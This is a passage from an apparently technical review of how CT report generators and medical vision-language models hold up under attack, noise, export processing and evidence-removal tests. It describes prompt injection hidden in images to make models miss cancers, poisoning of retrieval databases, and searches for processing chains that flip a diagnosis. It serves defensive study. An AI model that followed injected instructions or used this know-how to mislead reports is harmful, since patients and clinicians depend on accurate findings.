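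NV-Reason-CT crops the scan around the lungs and clips values below that of air, so the attack could brighten the air outside the body but not darken it. This limits the advantage of placing the perturbation there, where it would not overlap any finding.

The attention part of the loss also requires visual tokens that correspond to places in the scan. NV-Reason-CT's tokens do, so an attacker could try to shift attention from one place to another. Jolia's language model receives only one visual token, so its attention can't be shifted between places in the scan, although a similar attack might still work on Jolia's encoder.

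CLIP can't process a 3D volume. The attacker would need a 3D substitute such as CT-CLIP, and perturbations made with it might not transfer to the model under attack. PGD perturbations transferred poorly even between CT segmentation models trained on the same scans. The attacker would also have to steer the scan towards a different target. MedFocusLeak steers the image towards a picture of written words, which works because CLIP can read to some extent, but a CT encoder may not be able to read at all.

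A chatbot that receives exported slices is much closer to the models in these experiments. The main difference is that it receives several images instead of one. A 7 mm nodule appears on only one or two slices if they are 5 mm apart, so an attacker would need to alter only those slices to hide it. A large liver tumour may appear on 20, and the attack would have to work on nearly all of them at once.

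### Instructions hidden in images and prompts

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker gives the model an instruction that it follows instead of the user's request. This requires no gradients or surrogate model. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of this on medical images, with 594 attacks on four models from 2024. The models are now old, but later work has used the design as a template.

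Clusmann and colleagues took 18 images of confirmed cancers, including three single CT slices of the liver, and tried to make each model describe the organ as healthy. They put the instruction in the text prompt, in the image, or in another image that the model received just before. Instructions written in an image were easy to see, nearly the same shade as the background, or very small. The researchers ran every version three times, and a physician judged whether the answer missed the lesion. They counted an answer as harmless if the model refused or openly stated that it had ignored the lesion as instructed.

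| Model | Lesions missed, no attack | Lesions missed, with injection | Net share of detected lesions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 86% |

Clusmann and colleagues define the attack success rate as the rise in missed lesions, which was 67% for GPT-4o and 51% for Reka Core. But Reka Core found fewer lesions before the attack, so its misses could rise less. The last column divides the rise by the share of lesions each model found before the attack. By this measure, the two models were equally vulnerable.

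Faint text, which a person could easily overlook, worked about as well as clearly visible text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. It worked less well on the Claude models. The miss rate fell from 69% with clearly visible text to 14% with faint text for Claude 3 Opus, and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 14% is below Claude 3 Opus's miss rate with no attack, which shows how noisy results from 18 images are. The average success rate over the four models was 58% on CT and 32% on ultrasound, but each figure comes from only three images.

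Reminding the model to behave ethically helped only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cutting the share of successful injections from 65% to 28%. For the other three models, neither this reminder nor having a second copy of the model check the first answer made a significant difference. The second copy receives the same corrupted image, so it isn't an independent check.

Prompt injection still worked about half the time a year later, on models from 2025. Shiroshima and Takemoto also tested it on their 18 cases, with instructions in the text and in the image. It succeeded 38% of the time on MedGemma, 48% on Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% on GPT-5 and 69% on Claude 4.1 Opus. The two studies may have counted successes differently, so these figures don't show whether models have become safer.

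Shiroshima and Takemoto suggest that medical training made MedGemma more resistant, but the model might instead be worse at reading small text or following instructions. One medical model isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. The models also rank differently under pixel attacks, where GPT-5 was the most vulnerable to transfer and Claude 4.1 Opus was fairly resistant. A hospital therefore can't use a good result on one kind of attack as evidence about the other.

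### Can a 3D encoder read?

Text in an image affects a model only if the encoder can recognize the letters. Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, measured how large the letters must be, using photographs of skin lesions and three CLIP-family encoders. They put a false diagnosis on the image and checked whether the encoder's output moved towards the meaning of those words rather than those of unrelated phrases of similar length.

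For BiomedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, the difference with the false diagnosis averaged 0.37 on a similarity scale. With neutral text of the same size and contrast in the same position, it was 0.04, which could be due to chance. Blur and JPEG compression moved the output almost as far as the false diagnosis did, but not toward any diagnosis. The encoder therefore responded to the meaning of the words, not only to the damage they did to the image.

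The effect was absent when the letters were less than about 6 pixels high at the encoder's input, rose steeply between 6 and 10 pixels, and then levelled off. These encoders shrink every image to 224 × 224 pixels, so text that is legible in a large photograph can become too small to have any effect. In one example, the letters were 2.6 pixels high after the software shrank the whole photograph, but 9.1 pixels high if it first cropped the photograph to the lesion.

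NV-Reason-CT's input voxels are 2 mm wide, so letters 8 voxels high would be 16 mm tall on the patient, large enough for a radiologist to notice unless the contrast is very low. Text on a single layer of voxels would also occupy only one of the eight layers in each block that becomes a token.

The main obstacle may be the training data rather than the size of the text. CLIP learned from captioned web images, many of which contain writing that matches the caption. CT-CLIP and COLIPRI learned from CT volumes, where patient details are normally in the file header, not the voxels, so recognizing letters or words would have helped them little in training. Nobody seems to have tested this on a 3D encoder. A test that found no effect would need to report the letter size, as Paul and colleagues recommend, to show that the text was not too small.

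A general chatbot can read text on the exported slices it receives. Viewing software often prints the patient's name and the scan settings in the corners of an exported image, so a few extra words there might go unnoticed.

Irshad and colleagues also altered the text prompt, which is a more realistic way to attack a CT report generator because the language model processes every word of the prompt, regardless of what the encoder can read. But the success rates measured on chatbots may not apply to CT generators, because developers train chatbots to follow almost any request and CT generators to carry out only a few. A generator that has learned to write a report whatever the prompt contains might ignore an unfamiliar instruction. A false statement in the usual format, such as a wrong nodule count in CT-CHAT's prompt, would probably mislead it more easily.

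### How CT generators use past reports

Some CT report generators add text to the prompt themselves. They search a database of past reports and give the closest matches to the language model as examples, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). CLarGen retrieves five whole reports, and AdaRAG-CT, the generator in *Beyond the Embedding Bottleneck*, retrieves single sentences.

AdaRAG-CT's database holds 572,291 sentences from CT-RATE's training reports, sorted by organ. While writing a report, the model can produce a marker that triggers retrieval for the next sentence. It then drafts that sentence, and the software searches the database for similar ones. The model discards its draft and rewrites the sentence with three retrieved sentences in its prompt. It uses retrieval an average of 1.48 times per report, and 22% of reports use none. Clinical F1 was 0.480 with retrieval and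 0.462 with retrieval switched off.

Retrieved text can be unhelpful even without an attacker, because many sentences in radiology reports describe normal anatomy. *CPR-RAG* (Yang, Kim and Kim, 2026) removes stock normal sentences from the retrieved text and favours candidates whose diseases tend to occur together. This improved the clinical accuracy of several CT report generators. The filter would probably remove a false normal sentence that an attacker planted to hide a finding, but it would let through a false abnormality that fits the patient's other diseases.

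The closest thing to a poisoning test on CT replaced the sentences retrieved by AdaRAG-CT with random ones from the training reports, or with abnormal findings from the wrong organ. Clinical F1 fell to 0.462 in both cases, the same as with retrieval switched off, so the bad sentences removed the benefit of retrieval but did no further measurable harm to F1. The overlap scores didn't fall, and BLEU for single words rose from 0.496 to 0.513.

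This is only mildly reassuring. A model describing the lungs can easily ignore a sentence about the aorta, and a random sentence often describes a normal finding, which is harmless. An attacker would plant believable but false sentences about the right organ. F1 would also miss the error if a retrieved sentence led the model to report the wrong size for a nodule or place it in the wrong lung.

### Poisoned databases in X-ray and pathology experiments

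Deliberate poisoning has so far targeted databases of 2D images. In *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025) assumed that an attacker could add image-report pairs to a hospital's database through its routine updates. Their attack, MedThreatRAG, adds reports with reversed findings, synthetic X-rays, and pairs in which the image and the report contradict each other. They tested it on two VLMs answering questions about chest X-rays from two public collections.

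| F1 on X-ray questions | LLaVA-Med, IU X-ray | LLaVA-Med, MIMIC-CXR | Qwen-VL, IU X-ray | Qwen-VL, MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 58.0 | 88.4 | 53.6 | 75.5 |
| Clean database | 79.0 | 91.5 | 72.5 | 86.0 |
| 15% mixed poisoning | 59.3 | 81.0 | 65.2 | 78.3 |
| 35% mixed poisoning | 51.4 | 74.9 | 57.4 | 68.2 |

At 35% poisoning, three of the four combinations did worse than the same model without retrieval. With AdaRAG-CT, the model only fell back to its unaided level. The results probably differ because Zuo and colleagues chose misleading content rather than random content. Altering the text did more harm than altering the images, except for LLaVA-Med on MIMIC-CXR. For LLaVA-Med on IU X-ray, poisoning only the text at 35% lowered F1 to 53.7, while poisoning only the images lowered it to 67.2.

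But 35% is a large share, about 200,000 sentences in AdaRAG-CT's database. An attacker who could alter past reports on that scale would have little need for a subtle attack on the generator, and the altered records would be a serious problem for a hospital even if it didn't use AI.

In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used 40 poisoned entries, under 1% of the retrieval database, without knowing which images users would later submit. Chest X-rays look much alike, so their representations lie close together. The attack sorts a sample of the database into 40 clusters and uses PGD to move the representation of one poisoned image towards the centre of each cluster, where it is likely to closely match many future patients' images. In one example, the share of searches that returned a poisoned image in the top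 five results rose from 0.01% to 5%.

The reports attached to these images contain subtle errors. Yang and colleagues found that models tend to detect and correct outright errors, so they used a language model to change the severity, the likely diagnosis or the urgency of follow-up in ways that radiologists might also disagree about. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4.5 and LLaVA-Med on two chest X-ray collections and three collections of tissue images. Performance was 8.78% lower on average than with a clean database.

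That average includes many searches that returned no poisoned entry. When a search did return one, GPT-5's X-ray reports scored lower for factual consistency. The score fell from 84.9 with clean retrieval to 69.4 on the IU X-ray collection, and from 45.2 to 27.8 on MIMIC-CXR. Without any retrieval, GPT-5 scored 61.1 on IU X-ray and 33.3 on MIMIC-CXR. A poisoned example was therefore worse than no example on MIMIC-CXR, though apparently not on IU X-ray. These comparisons are rough because the poisoned cases are a subset and may be easier or harder than the rest.

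Filters for unusual images, unusual text or mismatched image-text pairs barely reduced how often the attack's entries were retrieved. The attack also leaves the patient's own scan unaltered, so checking new scans for perturbations would not detect it.

### What poisoning might do to CT reports

Yang and colleagues say they have not tested 3D scans because suitable datasets are lacking. That seems too pessimistic, since AdaRAG-CT already searches the scans and reports in the CT-RATE dataset.

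The text half of the attack should carry over to CT with little change, because a language model receives retrieved sentences in the same form whether they came from X-ray or CT reports. However, Yang and colleagues gave the model one retrieved entry at a time, while AdaRAG-CT uses three sentences and CLarGen uses five reports, so genuine examples might outweigh a poisoned one.

Whether the image half of the attack would also work on CT depends on how the software searches. One of AdaRAG-CT's two search methods finds the 20 training scans that look most similar to the patient's and searches only their sentences. An attacker could exploit this method by planting a scan that resembles many others. The encoder might make that easy, because 90% of the variance in its representations lies in about 9 of 256 dimensions for the lungs and in 5 for the heart. It may therefore place CT scans as close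 together as the X-rays that Yang and colleagues exploited.

The other method ignores the images and compares the model's draft sentence with every sentence for that organ. A perturbed scan in the database would not help an attacker, and planted text would have to resemble the draft. The two methods gave almost the same clinical F1, so a hospital worried about poisoned images could use the text search with little loss in clinical F1.

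An attacker can also corrupt retrieval by altering the patient's image instead of the database, so that the search returns the wrong cases. In Paul and colleagues' experiment, a false diagnosis on the skin photograph raised the share of non-cancer cases among the five retrieved by 37 percentage points when the software cropped the photograph first, and by 10 points when it did not. With cropping, the retrieved cases and the VLM's final answer were both wrong and agreed with each other for 55% of the images. Some of these errors would have happened without the attack, but the agreement is the main problem because a doctor might take it as confirmation.

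AdaRAG-CT could fail in the same way. It uses the same organ representations to find similar scans and to describe the patient's scan to the language model, so one perturbation could affect both. The text search avoids only part of this problem because its query is a sentence that the model drafts from those representations. CLarGen's language model doesn't receive the image, so if a poisoned report agreed with the classifier's labels, the model couldn't detect that the report's other details didn't match the scan.

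## Tests with noise, lower dose and image processing

A CT report generator receives images that vary even when nobody is attacking it, because hospitals use different scanners, doses and software. These differences can exceed a typical perturbation budget. *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (2025) compared scans of a phantom at several doses. Reducing the dose from 14 to 1 mGy changed the voxels by a root mean square of 39 HU on one Siemens scanner and 131 HU on one Philips scanner. By comparison, an attack on Merlin with a budget of 4/255 can't change any voxel by more than 31 HU.

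### How dose, reconstruction and export change the voxels

At a lower dose, fewer X-ray photons reach the detector. Their number varies randomly, and the reconstruction turns this variation into grain. Noise is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the dose, so a quarter of the dose gives about twice the noise. The scanner settings in *Evaluation of Image Noise from Computed Tomography in an Organ-Specific Anthropomorphic Phantom* (2026) roughly follow this rule. Doubling the noise index, the scanner's target noise level, from 15 to 30 lowered the minimum tube current from 50 to 11 mA. Grain makes single voxels brighter or darker but hardly changes the average over a region.

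Taking X-ray views from fewer angles (sparse-view CT) can also reduce dose or scan time, but the missing views leave straight streaks across the whole image. Voxels along a streak change together, so averaging neighbours doesn't remove it. *Tomographic Foundation Model* (2025) reports a structural similarity (SSIM) of only 0.479 between a standard sparse-view reconstruction and the reference image.

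Metal implants cause streaks too, because they absorb nearly all the X-rays along some lines and leave the detector with too few photons. Metal and bone also absorb low-energy X-rays more strongly than high-energy ones, an effect called beam hardening. It can make the middle of a uniform object look darker than its edge (cupping).

The reconstruction kernel is a filter that sets the sharpness of the image. A sharp kernel strengthens edges and noise, while a smooth one weakens both, so two volumes from the same measurements can differ in almost every voxel. In *RIQE* (2026), a statistical model of CT image quality, abdominal scans with different vendors and kernels were about half as far apart statistically as full-dose and reduced-dose versions of the same slices. Slice thickness varied along with the kernel, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either.

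Thick slices average different tissues into one voxel, which lowers the contrast of small nodules. Suppose a 3 mm nodule has a value of 30 HU and the lung around it has a value of -850 HU. If the whole nodule lies inside one 5 mm slice, the voxel at the nodule's centre is 60% nodule and 40% lung, so its value is about -322 HU and its contrast with the lung drops from 880 HU to 528 HU. If the nodule lies half in one slice and half in the next, the contrast is only 264 HU in each.

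Exporting a scan as ordinary pictures permanently removes information. *RadAgent* (2026), an AI agent that interprets chest CT, uses a preset window 350 HU wide and centred on 50 HU for the middle of the chest. Everything below -125 HU becomes black, everything above 225 HU becomes white, and an 8-bit picture stores the rest in steps of about 1.4 HU. This turns nearly all lung tissue black, so a model can't use the picture to recognise emphysema. Shrinking the picture blurs fine detail, and JPEG compression discards weak patterns.

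### Random noise, shifts and thick slices

Models that classify or detect findings in CT volumes seem to tolerate random noise fairly well. In *Structured Spectral Graph Representation Learning for Multi-label Abnormality Analysis*, Di Piazza, Lazarus and colleagues (2026) tested CT-SSG, their classifier for 18 abnormalities, on CT-RATE scans with added Gaussian noise. Macro-F1 was stable up to a noise standard deviation of 0.025 and fell mildly as it rose to 0.07. CT-SSG maps the range from -1000 to 200 HU onto 0 to 1, so these values correspond to 30 and 84 HU. Shifting the scan up or down by up to 30 slices (22.5 mm) did not change macro-F1.

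On this scale, a budget of 4/255 is 19 HU, so CT-SSG tolerates random noise stronger than a typical attack. It may still fail against the attack itself, since the segmentation models that Malik and colleagues tested withstood random noise but not PGD. Gaussian noise may also be easier to handle than real CT noise. If it is independent in every voxel, it largely cancels out when a model combines neighbouring voxels. Real noise cancels less because the reconstruction spreads it over several neighbours.

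*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar tolerance in a lung nodule detector, whose performance barely changed as the simulated dose fell. Slices 5 mm thick lowered performance more. The paper's explanation is that added noise averages to zero and leaves the nodule's shape intact, while thick slices reduce its contrast.

This explanation has an exception at the low end of the HU range. Most of the generators described earlier clip values below -1000 HU, which limits how much noise can darken very dark tissue but not how much it can brighten it. For a voxel at -980 HU and noise with a standard deviation of 50 HU, clipping raises the average by about 12 HU. Low-dose noise could therefore make severe emphysema look slightly denser than it is, though probably not by enough to matter on its own.

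Noise also degrades results for small structures more than for large ones. *Characterizing the Radiation Dose to Measurement Accuracy Relationship across Multiple Metrics* (2026) tested organ segmentation at simulated low doses. Dice scores stayed high for the liver and lungs but fell further for the first lumbar vertebra, which the software sometimes failed to segment at all.

In *REFORM-3D*, Assefa, Naseer and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of slice spacing on encoders. They resampled a CT volume from 1 mm slices to 3 and 5 mm and measured how much the encoder's summary of it changed, using one minus the cosine similarity. Summaries from the VoCo encoder changed less than those from their own Med3DINO-SA, but a classifier trained on VoCo's features at one spacing worked less well at another. Assefa and colleagues conclude that a stable summary is not enough to establish robustness.

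Resampling can also do more harm than the look of the image suggests. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine VLMs on ordinary pictures with 133 kinds and strengths of distortion. A severe loss of brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while a mild blur that shuffles nearby pixels lowered it by 8.1. The worst distortions, which included enlarging the image, lowered it by up to 34 points. A radiologist's opinion that a processed scan looks fine is therefore weak evidence that a VLM will handle it well, although nobody has repeated this comparison on CT volumes.

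### Questions about degraded CT slices

The most direct test of VLMs on degraded CT used questions about single slices. In *Perceive and Calibrate*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) took images and questions from SLAKE, a public medical dataset, and simulated sparse-view and low-dose CT. In a separate test, they left the images unchanged and put typing errors in the questions by adding, deleting, swapping or replacing letters. The table shows accuracy on the closed questions, which have a fixed set of answers.

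| Model, closed CT questions | Clean | Sparse view | Low dose | Typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 79.6% | 78.2% | 79.3% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 70.7% | 65.7% | 67.9% | 66.8% |
| InternVL-3-9B | 78.6% | 67.9% | 71.4% | 62.9% |
| Lingshu-7B | 78.6% | 77.1% | 75.7% | 69.3% |

The paper gives two sets of numbers for InternVL. The main results list 75.7% for clean images, 64.3% for sparse view and 59.3% for typing errors, and the supplement lists the values in the table. The drops are nearly the same in both sets, about 11 points for sparse view and 16 for typing errors, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which set is right.

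Open questions, which require a free answer, are closer to report writing. On these, even GPT-5-Mini's word overlap (ROUGE-1) fell from 49.2 to 42.8 with sparse-view images. Lingshu's fell from 75.1 to 59.8, although its accuracy on closed questions had barely changed. Lingshu had an advantage because its training included SLAKE. Sparse view lowered scores on open questions more than low dose did for three of the four models, which fits the idea that streaks are harder to average out than grain. But the order reversed on a second dataset, OmniMed, where the accuracy of another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fell from 54.7% to 47.8% with sparse view and to 43.1% with low dose.

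Typing errors hurt InternVL and Lingshu more than either kind of image degradation. A CT report generator with a fixed instruction avoids this problem, but one that also receives a typed patient history may not.

Xu and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't retrain the model. They first run about 100 pairs of clean and degraded images through the vision encoder and sort the resulting features into clusters for each kind of noise. For a new image, each layer of the encoder finds the nearest cluster, and the layers vote on the kind of noise. If the vote is for anything but "clean", the software corrects the features $f^{l}$ at every layer $l$:

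$$\hat{f}^{\,l} = f^{\,l} + \alpha\, p^{\,l}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05.$$

Here $p^{l}$ is the main direction from the features of degraded images to those of their clean counterparts. When a question is noisy, several copies of the model rewrite it, check for remaining errors and choose the best version.

The image correction recovered only part of the loss. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 73.5% on clean CT, 59.9% on sparse-view CT and 63.1% on sparse-view CT after correction. On low-dose CT, the correction raised accuracy from 65.9% to 67.9%, but an existing method that only changes the prompt reached 69.7%. Most of the published CT accuracies are multiples of 1/132, which suggests that the test had 132 CT questions. If so, the correction gained about four questions on sparse-view CT and three on low-dose CT. The text correction recovered more of the loss. An unrelated sentence lowered accuracy over all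 image types from 75.1% to 58.1%, and the correction brought it back to 70.9%.

The image correction also needs examples of each kind of noise in advance. An adversarial perturbation would probably not match any of the stored clusters, and an attacker who knew about the correction could account for it when optimising the perturbation.

*AgentCT* (2026) instead repairs the image before a model interprets it. A controller identifies low dose, sparse views or metal, runs the matching restoration tool, then checks the result and can run one more tool. Each test image had only one kind of degradation, so the tests did not cover cases such as a low-dose scan of a patient with a hip implant, which has two. Restoration can also remove real detail. In an example from *Tomographic Foundation Model*, a conventional denoiser blurred fine structures in a quarter-dose pelvis scan. If a restoration tool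 blurred a small nodule this way, the report could omit it, the kind of error restoration is meant to prevent.

*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also tested metal streaks and cupping on CT, among 40 kinds of distortion in eight types of medical image. Each distortion was adjusted to five levels of severity, from the mildest, with an SSIM above 0.90, to the most severe, with an SSIM of 0.50 to 0.59. Across all image types, accuracy on questions fell by 3.1 points for MedGemma and 36.1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The published VLM results don't separate CT from the other image types, so it isn't clear how much harm the CT distortions did.

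Captions seemed far more robust, losing less than 0.02 BLEU in every model. Cui and colleagues suggest that captions depend on high-level features that survive the distortion. The choice of score is at least as likely an explanation, because BLEU measures word overlap and can change little when a finding is reversed. In a separate task, a fine-tuned MedGemma's success rate at drawing a box around a structure fell from 65.4% to 22.3%. Distortion can evidently destroy information about location, and a caption's BLEU score might not reflect that loss.

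### Searching for the worst processing chain

All these tests measure the damage from a distortion chosen in advance. *CoDA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for a combination of ordinary-looking processing steps that makes a model fail, so it falls between a degradation test and an adversarial attack.

CoDA has three stages. The first multiplies the image by a smooth field of brightness, so that one side may be slightly darker than the other. The second imitates reconstruction and display by changing the window, contrast curve and number of grey levels. The third shrinks, re-enlarges and compresses the image. The search can use any stage alone or combine two or three in this order, which gives seven possible chains.

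To keep the result plausible, Chen and colleagues require an SSIM of at least $\tau$, set to 0.90 or 0.80, over the whole image and again over the body alone. If the processed image $x_{\text{shift}}$ fails this test, the software blends it with the original $x$:

$$x_{\alpha} = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,x_{\text{shift}},$$

using the largest $\alpha$ that passes.

The targets were four medical versions of CLIP, which classify an image as normal or abnormal by comparing it with written descriptions of both. If $s_1$ is the similarity to the abnormal description and $s_0$ the similarity to the normal one, the search lowers $s_1 - s_0$ for abnormal images and raises it for normal ones until the classification is wrong. The search needs the model's scores and the correct diagnosis but no gradients. The CT test used 100 abnormal and 100 normal abdominal images from a trauma dataset. The table gives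 results for the stronger of two search methods, Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier attempts to choose the next.

| Model, abdominal CT | Clean accuracy | SSIM at least 0.90 | SSIM at least 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMed-CLIP | 57.5% | 29.0% | 22.0% |
| UniMed-CLIP | 54.0% | 15.5% | 8.5% |
| BMC-CLIP | 54.0% | 44.5% | 40.0% |
| Rad-CLIP | 50.0% | 44.0% | 30.0% |

The models could hardly diagnose these CT images before the attack, so UniMed-CLIP's fall from 54.0% to 8.5% does not show a large loss of diagnostic ability. Random guessing would score 50% on average, and with 200 images it would score between about 43% and 57% in 95% of experiments. Only BioMed-CLIP's score before the attack was outside that range, and only slightly.

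An accuracy of 8.5% is also much worse than guessing. It fell this low because the search used the correct diagnosis for each image to push the score the other way. A faulty export setting that treated all patients alike would leave a guessing model near 50%. The CT result therefore shows a real weakness, since plausible processing can control UniMed-CLIP's answer, but it doesn't measure how much diagnostic accuracy a hospital would lose through ordinary processing.

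The results on the other image types are better evidence of lost accuracy. Rad-CLIP scored 93.0% on clean brain MRI and 85.5% on clean chest X-rays, and CoDA lowered these scores to 50.5% and 28.0%.

Chen and colleagues argue that the stages do more damage together than separately. On CT, UniMed-CLIP kept 44.0% accuracy after brightness changes alone, 31.5% after display changes alone and 37.5% after export changes alone, compared with 8.5% in the full search. But the full search picks the worst of seven chains for each image, including the three single stages, so it should produce lower accuracy even if the stages don't interact.

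The repair method adds a small trainable layer to the frozen encoder. If $T$ is the table of visual tokens and $W$ a square matrix of new parameters, the layer replaces $T$ with

$$\tilde{T} = T + T W^{\top}.$$

Chen and colleagues train only $W$, using clean images. The training rewards correct answers, similar scores for two mildly processed versions of an image, and token patterns like those of a second model that had resisted the attack better. On saved CoDA images, this repair improved accuracy for all three image types but generally didn't restore it to the clean level.

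For CT, the second model was BMC-CLIP, whose accuracy on clean images was 54.0%. Training with it could make UniMed-CLIP's answers steadier but could do little to improve their diagnostic accuracy. Chen and colleagues also didn't repeat the search on the repaired model, so an attacker might find new chains that defeat it.

CoDA would need some changes to attack a CT report generator. Generators such as NV-Reason-CT take HU values from the original files, so display settings and JPEG compression normally have no effect. The attacker could instead vary the reconstruction kernel, slice thickness and simulated dose. CoDA's main advantage is that it searches over a handful of settings rather than millions of voxels. Someone who can only submit scans and read the reports could try a few hundred combinations, though they would have less to guide the search without the model's scores.

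### Scans from other hospitals

Nobody appears to have published a test of a 3D CT report generator on the same patients at different doses or with different kernels. Part of the data already exists, since CT-RATE contains more than one reconstruction of many scans. Researchers could compare the reports generated from two reconstructions of the same scan. They would need to check whether the reports are accurate as well as whether they agree, because a generator with the template collapse described in *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* could write the same normal report for both.

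The closest evidence comes from testing models on scans from a different hospital, which changes the scanner, the patients and the reporting style at once. Di Piazza and colleagues trained classifiers on the Turkish scans in CT-RATE and tested them on RAD-ChestCT, a US dataset. They tested CT-SSG and three encoders that CT report generators use, with a simple classifier on top of each encoder.

| Encoder | Report generator that uses it | AUROC, CT-RATE | AUROC, RAD-ChestCT |
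|---|---|---|---|
| COLIPRI | NV-Reason-CT (starting point) | 0.840 | 0.740 |
| Merlin | Merlin, Astra | 0.779 | 0.698 |
| CT-CLIP | CT-CHAT | 0.769 | 0.634 |
| CT-SSG | Small test generator | 0.836 | 0.746 |

All four models lost between 0.08 and 0.13 in AUROC. CT-SSG did slightly worse still on scans from Lyon, with an AUROC of 0.718. Some of the loss may come from the labels, because RAD-ChestCT shares only 16 of the 18 abnormalities and a different program extracted its labels from the reports. The Lyon data share nine of the 18 abnormalities.

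CT-SSG's macro-F1 fell from 57.2 on CT-RATE to 52.3 on the US data and 50.3 on the Lyon data. These drops understate the decline, because random guessing scored 27.8 on CT-RATE but 35.9 on the US data and 33.4 on the Lyon data. CT-SSG's lead over guessing therefore fell from 29 points on CT-RATE to 16 on the US data and 17 on the Lyon data. Di Piazza and colleagues also trained a report generator on CT-SSG's features, but they ran the noise and shift tests only on the classifier.

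An encoder may also respond to the scanner as strongly as to the disease. *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) used encoders to search for similar scans, and every model performed near chance. According to the paper, this is because the closest matches can share a manufacturer, protocol or kernel instead of a clinical finding. This is a concern for generators such as AdaRAG-CT, which can retrieve sentences from the most similar-looking scans. At a hospital with an unusual kernel, such a generator might retrieve sentences about patients whose scans have a similar texture but who have different diseases.

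Among complete report generators, Astra has been tested most broadly. Wang and colleagues trained it on 90,678 scans from five sites and ran it without further training on six external datasets. On three abdominal datasets, it scored 0.226, 0.233 and 0.455 on FORTE, which checks keywords for a lesion's size, location, features and diagnosis. The best competing models scored 0.116, 0.134 and 0.150. Before training, they had rewritten all the reports in a common style, which improved Astra's accuracy on the external datasets. Differences in how hospitals write reports may therefore explain some of the apparent weakness on unfamiliar scans.

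On a label-based score, Astra beat HuluMed-32B by 0.550 to 0.381 on CT-RATE but by only 0.432 to 0.392 on volumes assembled from screenshots. The poorer image format may have hurt Astra more than HuluMed. But Astra also trained on CT-RATE, which would have increased its lead on that dataset, and the screenshots show different patients. Running both models on screenshots of the CT-RATE test scans would isolate the effect of the image format.

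## Tests that remove or move the evidence in the scan

Tests that delete or move evidence in a scan measure evidence dependence, the degree to which a stated finding disappears along with the part of the scan that shows it. A good report generator should keep its findings despite noise, lower doses and poor export settings, because these don't change the patient's disease, but it should stop reporting a nodule that someone has deleted from the scan. These tests can therefore catch a model that doesn't change its report when it should, a failure that noise tests and attacks overlook.

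Results on unedited scans suggest that generators differ in how much their reports depend on the scan. Corbière and colleagues found that NV-Reason-CT reported atelectasis in 47% of the CT-RATE patients whose reference reports mention it and in 11% of the others, a difference of 36 percentage points. For CT-CHAT the difference was only 8 points, so its statements about atelectasis seem to depend little on the patient. But comparing patients can't show which part of a scan a model used. NV-Reason-CT might detect fluid around the lung and add atelectasis because the two often occur together. Editing a single scan can show whether the model used the atelectasis itself or the fluid.

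### Erasing an organ

Liu, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *ORGANIC-3D*, ran a broad set of such tests on CT volumes, using seven public VLMs and eleven public encoders. Their main test erases whole organs. If voxel $i$ has the value $V_i$ in the original scan, its value after the edit is

$$\tilde{V}_i = \begin{cases} c + \epsilon_i & \text{inside an erased organ or within 2 mm of it,} \\ V_i & \text{everywhere else.} \end{cases}$$

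The fill value $c$ is -100 HU (fat) or 40 HU (soft tissue), and $\epsilon_i$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 15 HU. In the edited scan, a kidney with a tumour appears as a grainy grey patch in the shape of the kidney.

Any edit might change an answer just by making the scan look odd, so Liu and colleagues also erase a control organ. If the question is about a mass in the right kidney, erasing both kidneys should change the answer, but erasing the stomach should not. The score is the share of correctly stated findings that the model withdraws when the affected organ is erased, minus the share it withdraws when the control organ is erased. A model that withdraws 70 of 100 findings in the first case and 5 in the second scores 65%. The test leaves out ten findings defined by size or shape, such as an enlarged heart, presumably because an erased organ keeps its outline.

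These scores come from yes/no answers rather than written reports. Liu and colleagues asked each model whether a finding was present and counted the finding as stated if the model gave "Yes" a probability of at least 0.5.

| Model | AUROC of answers, CT-RATE | AUROC, matched patients, CT-RATE | Findings withdrawn beyond control, CT-RATE | Findings withdrawn beyond control, Merlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
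| CT-CHAT | 0.675 | 0.588 | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 0.715 | 0.647 | 28.6% | 17.9% |
| OmniCT | 0.805 | 0.735 | 57.7% | 10.2% |
| Hulu-Med | 0.808 | 0.731 | 59.8% | 10.0% |
| NV-Reason-CT | 0.863 | 0.809 | 67.4% | 46.4% |
| ORGANIC-3D, plain fine-tuning | 0.821 | 0.761 | 30.7% | 46.6% |
| ORGANIC-3D, full training | 0.863 | 0.828 | 96.8% | 96.2% |

More accurate models tended to depend more on the right organ, but not always. The version of ORGANIC-3D with plain fine-tuning answered chest questions slightly better than OmniCT and Hulu-Med, yet withdrew only about half as many findings. CT-CHAT's 1.1% on the abdominal scans in Merlin is weak evidence of how it uses the image, because its answers there were close to guesses (AUROC 0.534).

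The edit may also be an unfair test of models that have never encountered it. A lung filled with soft tissue at 40 HU contains no air, and a radiologist could reasonably call it consolidated or collapsed. A model that still answers "Yes" to a question about consolidation may therefore be right about the edited scan. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that erasing an organ removes the evidence without making the organ healthy. The problem mostly affects the lungs, since a kidney filled with fat doesn't look like one with a tumour, but lung findings make up much of CT-RATE.

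### Matched patients, lesions and sides

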